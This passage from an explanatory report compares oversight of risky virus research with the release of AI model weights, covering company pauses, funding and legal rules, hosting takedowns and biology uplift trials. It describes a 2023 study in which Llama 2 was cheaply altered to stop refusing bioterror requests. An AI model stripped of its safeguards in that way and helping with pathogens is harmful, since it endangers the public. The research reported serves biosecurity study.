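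The September halt closely resembles a laboratory closing after a leak. OpenAI stopped the activity that had caused a specific failure and changed the containment before starting again. The halt lasted only 11 days, partly because OpenAI could make the changes itself without waiting for a new national policy.

Anthropic slowed down without an incident prompting it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend). Smaller experiments continue. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making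 models more capable.

In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that the training delay of at least six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The small effect is not surprising, since Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments and its rivals have not stopped.

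Two or three more days to prepare help the rest of the world very little. But Anthropic gets six weeks to improve its security before it has a stronger model to protect, and if it uses them well, the pause could be worthwhile even though it hardly slows AI down. The estimate also suggests that the public loses little from the pause, because if dangerous capabilities arrive only days later, useful ones probably do too. Most of the loss falls on Anthropic, which may lose customers to a competitor.

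Both companies mostly release hosted models, so they could still withdraw a model after release, as Anthropic did in June. An open-weight developer can't withdraw weights that others have downloaded, so any pause has to come before release.

### Open-weight releases that developers put off

Few developers have publicly delayed an open-weight release for safety, but OpenAI did so with gpt-oss. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, first postponed the model in June 2025 because researchers had found something promising to add. On 11 July, a week before the new date, he postponed it again to allow more safety tests, writing, "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." OpenAI released the model on 5 August with the results of its worst-case test.

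Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 had a different purpose, since the company already knew what its model could do and mainly needed time for defences.

Other delays had nothing to do with safety. In April 2025, Meta announced a very large model called Llama 4 Behemoth and intended to publish its weights, as it had with earlier Llama models. The next month, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had delayed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. A developer that withholds a disappointing model has an obvious reason to call the decision caution, so outsiders should ask what tests it ran during the delay.

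A pause on release comes too late once people have downloaded the weights. In April 2024, a team at Microsoft posted the weights of a model called WizardLM-2, then took them down within about a day because it had forgotten a required test for toxic output. People had already downloaded the model, and they posted their copies elsewhere. Nobody seems to have been harmed, but Microsoft would have been just as unable to recall those copies if the missing test had been for help with biological weapons.

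### How long a pause should last

The waiting formula gives a rough idea of the best length for a pause. In it, q is the chance that waiting reveals a danger if there is one, and r is the chance that someone else releases an equivalent anyway. Both rise as the pause goes on, but only a higher q favours waiting.

Suppose that the developer's tests take one month on average to reveal a danger, and that a rival takes four months on average to release an equivalent, which is Epoch AI's recent estimate of the gap between closed and open models. If each is equally likely to happen in any month, then after t months

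q = 1 − e^(−t) and 1 − r = e^(−t/4).

In the earlier figures, the chance of danger is 0.05 and withholding a dangerous model brings a net benefit of 90. If each month of waiting subtracts 0.5, the net gain from a pause of t months is 4.5 × q × (1 − r) − 0.5t.

| Length of pause | q | 1 − r | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 0.39 | 0.88 | 1.3 |
| 1 month | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.7 |
| 2 months | 0.86 | 0.61 | 1.4 |
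| 4 months | 0.98 | 0.37 | −0.4 |
| 6 months | 1.00 | 0.22 | −2.0 |

The best length for a pause is a little over a month. After that, the developer learns less each week, and it becomes more likely that a rival has made the decision pointless.

If the tests take a year on average instead of a month, no pause is worthwhile, because each month of waiting then gains less than 0.4 and loses 0.5. So a developer or government that stops work without paying anyone to run the tests may do worse than one that never stops. The American funding pause had roughly this problem, since it delayed virologists' work by three years while nobody made the most important measurements.

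All the figures except the four-month lag are invented. The calculation leaves out the defences that other people build during the pause, which were the purpose of Z.ai's delay, and including them would favour a longer pause. It also ignores any rival's release after the pause ends. A release soon afterwards would favour a shorter pause, because withholding the model would then prevent little harm.

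### Rivals

The voluntary pause of 2012 could not be enforced, but it lasted a year because few laboratories could do the experiments, the leading ones had signed on, and the American agencies that funded much of the work promised to respect it. It broke down when some countries had rules for the research and others did not.

The 2014 funding pause also affected research outside the United States that relied on American money. Fouchier, in Rotterdam, had proposals on hold until it ended. The pause did not cover privately funded research, but Lipsitch wanted the government to extend it to include such work.

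A company that stops alone has much less influence over r. Anthropic's delay does not slow OpenAI or Google, and neither of those companies funds research at Moonshot or DeepSeek. A joint pause by the handful of companies at the frontier would be closer to what the flu researchers did. It would be harder to keep, because the companies would lose revenue to any competitor that cheated, whereas the virologists gave up a few papers. Fewer developers matter when the delay is to an open-weight release, because only one willing to post the weights of an equally capable model can undo it.

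### The case that pauses only cost time

Fouchier and his colleagues argued in 2012 that wild viruses would keep evolving whether or not laboratories studied them, so each month of delay left the world less prepared. STAT quoted Samuel Stanley, who chaired the NSABB when the funding pause ended, making the point more strongly: "Nature is the ultimate bioterrorist." Paul Duprex, a microbiologist at Boston University, described colleagues whose work had been in limbo and who had spent time justifying it. Scientists may leave a field after a few years of that and may not come back.

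The equivalent argument in AI is that attackers already have capable open models, and a pause deprives defenders of better ones. This argument is strongest when the pause covers everything, as with the tuberculosis grants, and weaker when safer work can continue. During the funding pause, Kawaoka's group kept studying how bird flu adapts to mammals without using live virus. Similarly, a developer that delays an open release can host the model, so most users lose little.

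How such halts end is a bigger problem for supporters of a pause. All three biological halts ran well past their planned length, and the two that have ended did so without the evidence that critics had asked for. In 2013 the researchers ended their own halt after deciding that they had met their aims. Officials ended the funding pause by adopting a policy, which they could do without knowing how likely an accident was. The end of the 2025 suspension depends on agencies finishing their own paperwork, which the waiting scientists cannot speed up.

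OpenAI's September pause was easier to end because the company could check whether its training systems still had access to the internet. Deciding when misuse filters have improved enough for Anthropic to resume general release is harder, unless the company names a test and a passing score in advance. An open-weight developer should also decide beforehand what result would make it withhold the weights, and share that decision with someone outside the company. Otherwise a three-week delay may only postpone the release.

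## Who can stop a release before it happens

By the time the NSABB read the ferret papers, both groups had finished their experiments, Fouchier had described his at a conference, and journals had the manuscripts. The board concluded that reviewing a finished manuscript is too late, and that officials should look for such research when a scientist first applies for funding. A funder can turn down a proposal without censoring anyone, and at that stage there are no results to leak.

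Since the gain-of-function dispute, American policy has moved towards reviewing risky research at the funding stage. This approach is hard to apply to open-weight models because most of their developers never seek public funding.

### From manuscripts to grant proposals

The first policy came out on 29 March 2012, the day the board met to reconsider the papers. It required federal agencies to search the research they were funding for projects that used any of 15 dangerous microbes and toxins, including H5N1, and that might have one of seven effects, such as making the agent spread more easily. When an agency found one, it and the scientist agreed on a plan to reduce the risk. If no plan was good enough, the agency could classify the work, end the grant or ask the authors to redact their papers. A companion policy in 2014 required universities to look for such projects too.

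Yandell writes in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the government issued two more documents in February 2013, a month after the flu researchers ended their pause. One listed the conditions for HHS funding of experiments that might make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. Scientists were expected to share their results widely, so a project whose results would probably need redaction was not supposed to be funded.

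The HHS framework of December 2017 extended this kind of review to any pathogen likely to be both highly contagious and highly virulent in people. Klotz and Koblentz, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought its principles reasonable but wanted a stronger review process. In its first five years the HHS panel reviewed only a handful of projects, partly because the funding agency decided which ones to refer. In 2018 the panel cleared new work by Kawaoka's and Fouchier's groups, which the public learned from journalists the following year.

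COVID-19 showed that a virus can cause a disaster even if it kills only a small share of the people it infects, which exposed a gap in the framework. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times* that the NSABB was proposing to extend reviews to pathogens with low fatality rates. The board had also discussed software that could work out how to make a pathogen spread faster.

The White House published a new policy in May 2024. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), it covered more experiments than the previous one but fewer than an earlier proposal. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch, the epidemiologist who had campaigned for tighter rules, gave it an A minus. He found it much clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the government would not give the public detailed information about risky projects.

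This policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump directed the White House science office by executive order to revise or replace it within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that until the office did so, it was unclear whether the older policies still applied. The office missed its deadline. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

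| Policy | Work it covers | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Federally funded work on 15 listed agents that might have one of seven effects | The funding agency, joined later by the university |
| 2017 | HHS proposals likely to create or strengthen a pathogen that is highly contagious and highly virulent | A panel from across HHS |
| 2024 | A longer list of agents, and work that could turn any pathogen into a pandemic threat | The university, then the funding agency, with a further review of the most dangerous work |
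| 2026 | Work on any biological agent that might have one of seven outcomes | The university, then one independent body for all agencies; the most dangerous work gets no federal money |

### The policy of July 2026

The current rules are in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). They define dangerous gain-of-function research as work with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of these outcomes:

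1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image molecules
2. weakening immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine
3. making it resist treatment or escape detection
4. making it more stable or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

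The work must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions. The definition mentions information hazards, so the harm can come from what a project reveals as well as from an escaped microbe.

This list is almost the same as the one from 2012. Back then, a project received a review if it involved one of 15 agents and might have one of these effects. Now the government will not fund such research on any agent if it meets the full definition. Fouchier and Kawaoka aimed for the fourth outcome, so they would find it very hard to get federal money for the ferret experiments today. 虎嗅网 points out that rebuilding the 1918 flu virus would fall under the seventh.

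If a project only might produce one of the seven outcomes, an agency can still fund it after a review. The scientist and a panel at the university first write a full assessment of risks and benefits, with a plan for avoiding banned work. The new independent body then advises the agency, normally within 90 days. The body must publish its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report each year on its recommendations.

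That answers part of Osterholm's 2012 complaint about NIH's conflict of interest. But the funding agencies set up the new body, its members can include officials, and it only makes recommendations. A law could give such a body more independence. According to GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, members of both chambers introduced bills in March 2025 to create an oversight board that would itself approve funding for high-risk research.

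Enforcement depends on what scientists declare. Everyone who applies for federal life-science money must state in writing whether the proposal meets the definitions, and the university must certify the answer. The review body may randomly audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. A scientist whose project unexpectedly turns into banned work must stop immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours. If the scientist fails to recognise and report it, both the scientist and the university can lose their current grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

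Agencies will also make compliance with the policy a formal condition of payment, using language from the False Claims Act. Under that law, the government can recover three times its losses from anyone who obtained money through a knowingly false statement.

The policy also applies to some privately funded research. A university that receives any federal life-science funding must report such research each year, whoever pays for it. Laboratories without this funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. According to a footnote, stopping all such research would require new legislation.

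Journals "should consider" setting up procedures to review potentially dangerous work, and their editors "could consider" reviewing it more strictly than usual, but these are only suggestions. The plan that a scientist accepts along with the funding controls publication earlier and more strongly. It may include telling a journal about the work before submitting it or limiting how the group shares information. An agency that had funded the ferret experiments on such terms could have enforced them, whereas the NSABB had to ask the scientists to cooperate.

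The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even using software to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government considers a security concern. The rules apply as soon as a proposal includes making the designed agent in a laboratory. The 2024 policy had at least encouraged universities to oversee computational work voluntarily. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the White House will set up a group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet.

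The new review excludes purely computational work, which is sensible because a prediction about a virus cannot infect anyone and a ban on computation would block a lot of harmless biology. But a university group with a federal grant could train a model to design viruses and post the weights without going through that review, unless the same proposal included laboratory work. The model could then help people make many different agents.

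### Reactions, and what had taken effect

In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026), the director of NIH, welcomed the first explicit ban on federal support for high-risk life sciences research. He wrote in a *Wall Street Journal* opinion article that funding agencies would no longer be able to judge their own work. He also wanted scientists to weigh the risks and benefits of every experiment, even those not counted as high-risk.

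Scientists who had wanted tighter rules were less sure. Lipsitch thought officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, believed the government intended to discourage infectious-disease research in general. She also said researchers often cannot predict an experiment's results, which is why they run it.

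The critics' best point is ASM's (2026) objection that the line between banned research and research that needs a review is ambiguous. The policy denies funding to projects with a "substantial risk" of one of the seven outcomes and requires a review for those with a "non-trivial likelihood," but it doesn't quantify either term. Two honest reviewers could easily classify the same project differently. With a five-year loss of funding at stake, a university's lawyers may advise dropping any project that comes close to the line. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of ASM said the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that helps to detect and treat disease.

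Clear guidance could settle some of this, but as of early December 2026 no agency was publicly known to have issued it or named the review body's members. The policy is dated 20 July, and the government released it on 28 July. Counting from the release, agencies had until 26 October to set up the body. The policy has two different deadlines for the guidance. One section allows 120 days, which ran out in November, and another allows 180, which runs into January 2027.

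The ban was formally in force and the older policies were gone, but the main practical effect was that the projects NIH had suspended in 2025 stayed suspended. Universities have until January to set up their own panels and appoint the contact people described in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026).

Secrecy about decisions was a weakness of the earlier system. Outsiders could not read the 2017 panel's reasons, so they had little chance to check whether it was too lenient or too strict. The annual reports may help with this. In *High Risk Research* (January 2026), GAO urged HHS to tell the public more about how it assesses and reduces the risks of this work.

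### Editors as the last check

Journals had promised to watch for dangerous papers long before the flu dispute. In February 2003, after the anthrax letters of 2001, editors of leading journals, including *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, published a joint statement on security. They agreed that an editor might sometimes conclude that a paper's harm would outweigh its benefits, and that in such a case "the paper should be modified, or not be published". The statement left that judgment to each editor.

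The *Proceedings* faced this decision two years later. Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford had modelled how an attacker could poison the American milk supply with botulinum toxin, and how the dairy industry could prevent it. Days before the paper's planned publication, Stewart Simonson, an HHS official, called it "a road map for terrorists" and asked the National Academy of Sciences, which owns the journal, not to publish it. By then reporters had advance copies, and Wein had written about the work in the *New York Times*.

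Bruce Alberts, the academy's president, delayed the paper for about a month and met with government officials. He then published it in full, with an editorial arguing that the relevant facts were already public and that the analysis would help people defend the milk supply. HHS still disagreed but had no power to prevent publication. Alberts was editing *Science* when Fouchier's paper arrived in 2011, and he agreed to a much longer delay. The delays differed partly because Wein and Liu had combined published information in a mathematical model, whereas Fouchier had new laboratory results that other groups wanted to keep from people who might misuse them.

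Scientists can now post a paper online as a preprint, before a journal editor or peer reviewer sees it. Screeners at bioRxiv, a biology preprint server that opened in 2013, can reject a dangerous paper, but they usually take only a day or two, while the NSABB's first review took more than five weeks. An author whose paper is rejected can still post it on a personal website.

In October 2022, a Boston University team also released a preprint without review by NIAID, whose grants had supported the team. The preprint described combining parts of two strains of the COVID-19 virus and reported how the hybrid affected mice. After it was public, a NIAID official said the agency had not known about the experiment and would have wanted to discuss it beforehand. The university replied that its own safety committee and the city's health commission had approved the work, and that the team had no duty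 to tell NIAID because the grants had not paid for the experiment itself.

AI developers depend on journals even less. DeepSeek posted the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on it that September. The reviewers' questions led the company to add useful information about safety, but people had already been downloading the model for eight months, so rejecting the paper would have had no effect on the release.

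### Who pays for a model

Public money pays for some open-weight models. The French government provided the supercomputer time for BLOOM, a language model that an international group of researchers released in 2022. Swiss public universities trained Apertus, released in 2025, on a national supercomputer. A government can require a worst-case test before it grants computing time, much as an American agency can now require a plan before it pays for work on a virus.

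But these models were not at the frontier. A company that trains a leading model usually funds it with private investment or revenue from other products, so no public grant committee sees the plan. Funding conditions would be most useful for biological models, many of which come from universities and non-profit institutes, but the July 2026 policy largely leaves that work alone.

Private investors could take over the funder's role. They see a company's plans early and can attach conditions to their money, such as an outside safety test before the company releases any weights. No investor is publicly known to have stopped an open release on safety grounds. Investors have a commercial reason to prefer a hosted model, because customers must pay the developer to use it. That reason disappears if the company gives its weights away to win users or weaken a competitor, and investors may then push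 for a faster release.

A chip supplier also deals with the developer early, but has less information to judge by. The same processors can train a weather model or a model that finds security flaws, and the supplier usually has no further control once it has sold them. Nvidia also earns more when more people run models on their own machines. A cloud firm that rents out chips is in a better position, because it can see how much computing a customer uses and can end the contract. But to judge what the customer is training, it would have to inspect private data or demand test results, and customers who objected could rent elsewhere or buy their own chips.

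### Where people post the weights

Most developers of open models post them on Hugging Face, but unlike at a journal, nobody there has to approve a model first. A developer creates an account, uploads the files and can make them public at once. The site scans for malware and can remove models that break its rules, and a developer can choose to make users apply for access. The site does not test whether each new model can help with weapons or hacking, which would be impossible with more than two million models.

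Hugging Face removes models after people have had a chance to download them. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher who makes YouTube videos, posted a model he had trained on an offensive discussion board. Hugging Face disabled downloads within days, after other researchers protested. By then, people had downloaded the model more than a thousand times, and copies remained available elsewhere.

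When one site tightens its rules, users can also move models to another. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the image-generator sharing site Civitai banned models made to imitate real people. In July, the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved thousands of these models to Hugging Face. Authors can likewise take a rejected paper to another journal, but moving weights takes an afternoon and doesn't require an editor's agreement.

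Hosting sites could still do more about the few releases that matter most. Only a few models each year approach the frontier, and they are usually easy to recognise from the developer, the file size and the announcement. Hugging Face could delay publishing such a model until the developer provided the results of a worst-case test. The site would have to decide which models to delay, and companies might accuse it of favouring rivals. It would also be restricting the kind of release its business depends on.

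Even a strict policy at Hugging Face would mainly slow down developers who wanted to use the site. Alibaba runs another large hosting site, the Chinese platform ModelScope. In September 2023 the French company Mistral released its first model by posting a link to a peer-to-peer download, in which users pass pieces of the file to each other, so no single site could take the model down.

### Company frameworks

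No grant committee or editor is involved, so the first and often the only review takes place inside the company. Many large developers have published safety frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. Under Meta's February 2025 framework, for example, the company would not release a model it rated high-risk and would stop developing one it rated critical.

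Özcan and colleagues found such promises uneven in 2025. Some companies had detailed procedures, while Mistral had published only a framework for filtering what users type, with no further tests of its models' capabilities. Meta released the first Llama 4 models without a public assessment against its own framework, which did not commit the company to publishing one. Özcan and colleagues concluded that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous, and that outsiders cannot verify whether either has followed its own rules. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy is better than none, but it has the same problem.

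The July 2026 policy requires university review panels with at least five members who have relevant expertise and no conflict of interest in the research under review. The members work for or with a university that wants the grant, so, like reviewers inside an AI company, they aren't fully independent. But they have to send their assessment to an outside body, keep records and check each approved project at least once a year. A university that seriously breaks these rules can lose its funding, while an AI company that ignores its own framework may face no penalty unless a law makes the framework binding.

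### What the law requires in Europe

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that make a general-purpose model available in the EU, including as a free download. Its rules for these models began to apply in August 2025. Every developer must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Most must also prepare technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model.

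Open models are exempt from those last two duties if the developer publishes the weights, architecture and usage information under a licence that lets people freely use, change and share the model. A licence that forbids commercial use does not qualify. The exemption is reasonable for small models because anyone can inspect the files.

The exemption does not apply if a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply to both open-weight and hosted models.

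The threshold misses some capable open models. A common estimate of the computing used in training is six times the number of parameters active for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens. DeepSeek V3, the model on which R1 was built, used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, so its main training run took about

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is a third of the European threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but somebody first has to notice the danger. Newer open models may well exceed the threshold, but if the developer keeps the figures private, outsiders cannot check.

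A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign agree to write a safety framework for models with systemic risk and, when they release such a model, to send the Commission a report on its risks and safeguards. Özcan and colleagues note that the code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users, because nobody can properly monitor an open-weight model after release. Mistral signed, Meta refused, and no major Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act, but can show their compliance in another way.

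A developer does not need the Commission's approval before it posts weights. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The law also lets it order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. Such an order could end access to a hosted model within hours. If the model is open-weight, the order could remove the official download page and punish the company, which may make other developers more careful, but copies already downloaded would remain.

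### What American states require

No general federal law covers the release of weights, so the main American rules come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Its strictest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

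The law applies to open-weight models because its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. A company that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable. But the company writes the framework and can change it if it publishes its reasons, so a careless company can set weak requirements for itself.

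In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have forbidden developers to release the largest models if there was an unreasonable risk that they would cause or enable a disaster. Supporters of open models argued that no developer could take responsibility for what strangers might do with altered copies, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The law he signed a year later requires companies to disclose the risks they find but does not forbid them to release the model.

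Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. It takes a similar approach to California's law and is due to apply from January 2027. Also in December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so companies cannot be sure how long either law will last.

A disclosure law can still influence a release. A company that has to publish a risk assessment may run better tests, and one that publishes a bad result will have trouble explaining why it went ahead. The law does little about a developer that tests poorly and honestly reports finding nothing. It also does nothing about a strong model trained with less computing than the law's threshold. DeepSeek V3 used about one thirtieth of the Californian threshold.

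### A developer that needs no one's permission

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that paid for its early models, so it didn't need grants or outside investors. It could publish its own technical reports and post weights on a Chinese site as well as on Hugging Face. A European fine would matter to such a company only if it did business in Europe, and an American state would struggle to collect a penalty from a firm with no office or assets in the country.

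That leaves the developer's staff and its government. Employees can object or refuse to take part, but the company can replace them. The government can forbid a release and punish the people responsible, if it wants to and finds out in time. Özcan and colleagues note that China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover both open and closed models but deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and much less with tests for dangerous new abilities. An order from Beijing could change this quickly, and no action by Hugging Face or the European Commission would have the same effect.

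The equivalent of this developer in biology is a private laboratory that has no federal grant and does not want to publish in a journal. The July 2026 policy can only encourage such a laboratory to behave well. But the laboratory still needs a high-containment building, trained staff, and suppliers of animals and DNA, and inspectors can visit it before it makes anything dangerous. By contrast, a developer that has finished training a model needs only an internet connection to release it.

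## What a paper gives its reader and what weights give their user

Fouchier's paper explained how his group had made H5N1 spread between ferrets, but a reader still needed a secure laboratory, animals, the virus and years of training to repeat the work. Much of that training builds tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and not from a written method. An experienced virologist, for example, can tell healthy cells from sick ones at a glance and knows which step of a procedure usually fails.

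A model can do some of the work itself, such as writing a program or analysing data, and it can also coach its user. A beginner whose experiment has failed can describe the result, or upload a photograph of it, and ask what went wrong. If this coaching can replace years of training, releasing a model is more dangerous than publishing the same information in a paper. Researchers test this by measuring uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than without one.

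### The 2023 study of open weights

In an early test, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, 2023) asked 17 people at a hackathon to pretend to be bioterrorists who wanted the 1918 flu virus. The participants ranged from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology. Each had one to three hours to question both Meta's released version of its open-weight model Llama 2 and a copy that other people had altered so that it would stop refusing requests.

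Participants had to state their evil intentions openly, so that even Llama 2's weak safeguards could detect them. This was meant to imitate a future model with near-perfect safeguards. The original Llama 2 almost always refused, while the altered version nearly always tried to help. No participant obtained everything needed to get the virus, though one came very close. Altering the model cost about $200, whereas renting the computers to train it from scratch would have cost an estimated $3 million to $6 million.

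Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to obtain pandemic viruses, however good the safeguards. They suggested making developers legally liable for very large harms that resulted from a release.

Critics objected that the study had no comparison group using only the internet. Gopal and colleagues themselves wrote that published sources already contained enough information to work out several ways to obtain the virus, and their participants could search the web as well as question the models. The study showed how cheaply someone could remove a model's refusals, but not whether the altered model helped people more than a search engine would have. The study is now mostly of historical interest, because Llama 2 is very weak by present standards and later studies have included an internet-only group.

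### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. The tasks, all done on a computer, came from eight tests relevant to biosecurity. Some were questions about viruses and laboratory problems, and others required programming. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. When working with AI, they could use several leading 2025 systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. When working without it, they could still use the internet.

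Access to models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The study's headline figure is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but this is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two percentages is about 3.5. On a difficult virology test, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without them, while experts using the internet scored 22%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may favor the novices. About 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards.

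One task, a long virology exercise, came close to comparing a model with a paper directly, because Zhang and colleagues gave every novice the key published paper. Novices who also had models scored 53% and those without scored 58%, which was not a meaningful difference. The researchers suspect that providing the paper changed the task from searching for information to reading. If so, models may help with such tasks mainly by finding the right source and explaining it, and someone who already has the source may gain little. This result is only suggestive, because the researchers accidentally left out a required part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

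### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial with real cells and equipment in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

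Over eight weeks, the participants used a harmless virus to attempt five tasks that resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and a stocked laboratory, but no instructions or teacher. The assessors did not know who had used a model.

Only four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. On individual tasks, the model users usually did a little better. For example, 69% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of those without models, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Model users also tended to get further through each task. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

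That range runs from a slight harm to more than a doubling because so few people finished. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. At the lower actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

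An attacker would also have to do much that the trial's participants did not, such as equipping a laboratory, obtaining materials unnoticed and combining the separate steps into one project.

### Why the two kinds of study disagree

The obvious explanation is that laboratory work requires manual skill and a trained eye, which text cannot provide. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold an instrument or what contaminated cells look like.

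Novices also made poor use of the models. In the laboratory study, 40% of the people with access to models never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model find the problem. In the computer study, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. A beginner may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong.

Test questions are also tidier than experiments. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* cautions that tests built around figures from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of routine work, such as failed experiments and conflicting observations. Even strong recent models struggle with some of this work. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five of them the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best two met about 40% of the criteria, which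 came from the scientists' own decisions. The models interpreted earlier experiments well and often had the knowledge they needed, but failed to apply it without a hint.

The models of 2025 also gave bad advice. In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) presented a new analysis of the Active Site trial by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. It examined a task in which participants had to choose materials and a method, which they could do entirely at the computer, before doing any laboratory work.

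Only 29 of the participants with models used the right materials and method in their final attempt, and 12 of them completed the task, a success rate of 41% in the hands-on part. The original study's count implied a rate of 21%, which suggested that hands-on work was the main problem. It had counted 56 participants as choosing the right materials, but many of them had ordered several materials and then used the wrong ones.

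Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Future trials could therefore find more uplift, but that is a prediction until novices try those models in a laboratory. The participants who chose the wrong materials might have failed in the laboratory even with the right ones.

The reanalysis makes the trial less reassuring than many people found it. Better models would make little difference if tacit knowledge were the only obstacle, but wrong advice was also an obstacle, and developers are already correcting it.

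Some developers now run small uplift trials before a release. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection, describes one in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a virus, using either Beam or the open-weight model Kimi K3. The trial compared Beam with Kimi K3 and not with the internet, so it bears only on Beam's marginal risk. It was too small for a statistically significant result and involved no laboratory work. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

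### One finding or many uses

The NSABB had trouble assessing Fouchier's paper, but its members knew what the paper was about. A general model uses the same weights to draft contracts, find software flaws and answer questions about viruses, and nobody can list all its uses before release.

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to a METR post (2026) by one of its researchers. It tested only one threat, a novice using a model to carry out known procedures. A trial of whether models help teams of experts design something new would be harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define.

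A reviewer is also more likely to make a mistake when judging a long list of uses. Suppose a reviewer is 98% sure that each of 20 uses is safe, and the chances are independent. The probability that at least one is dangerous is then 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If the reviewer were equally sure about a paper with a single finding, the chance of being wrong would be 2%.

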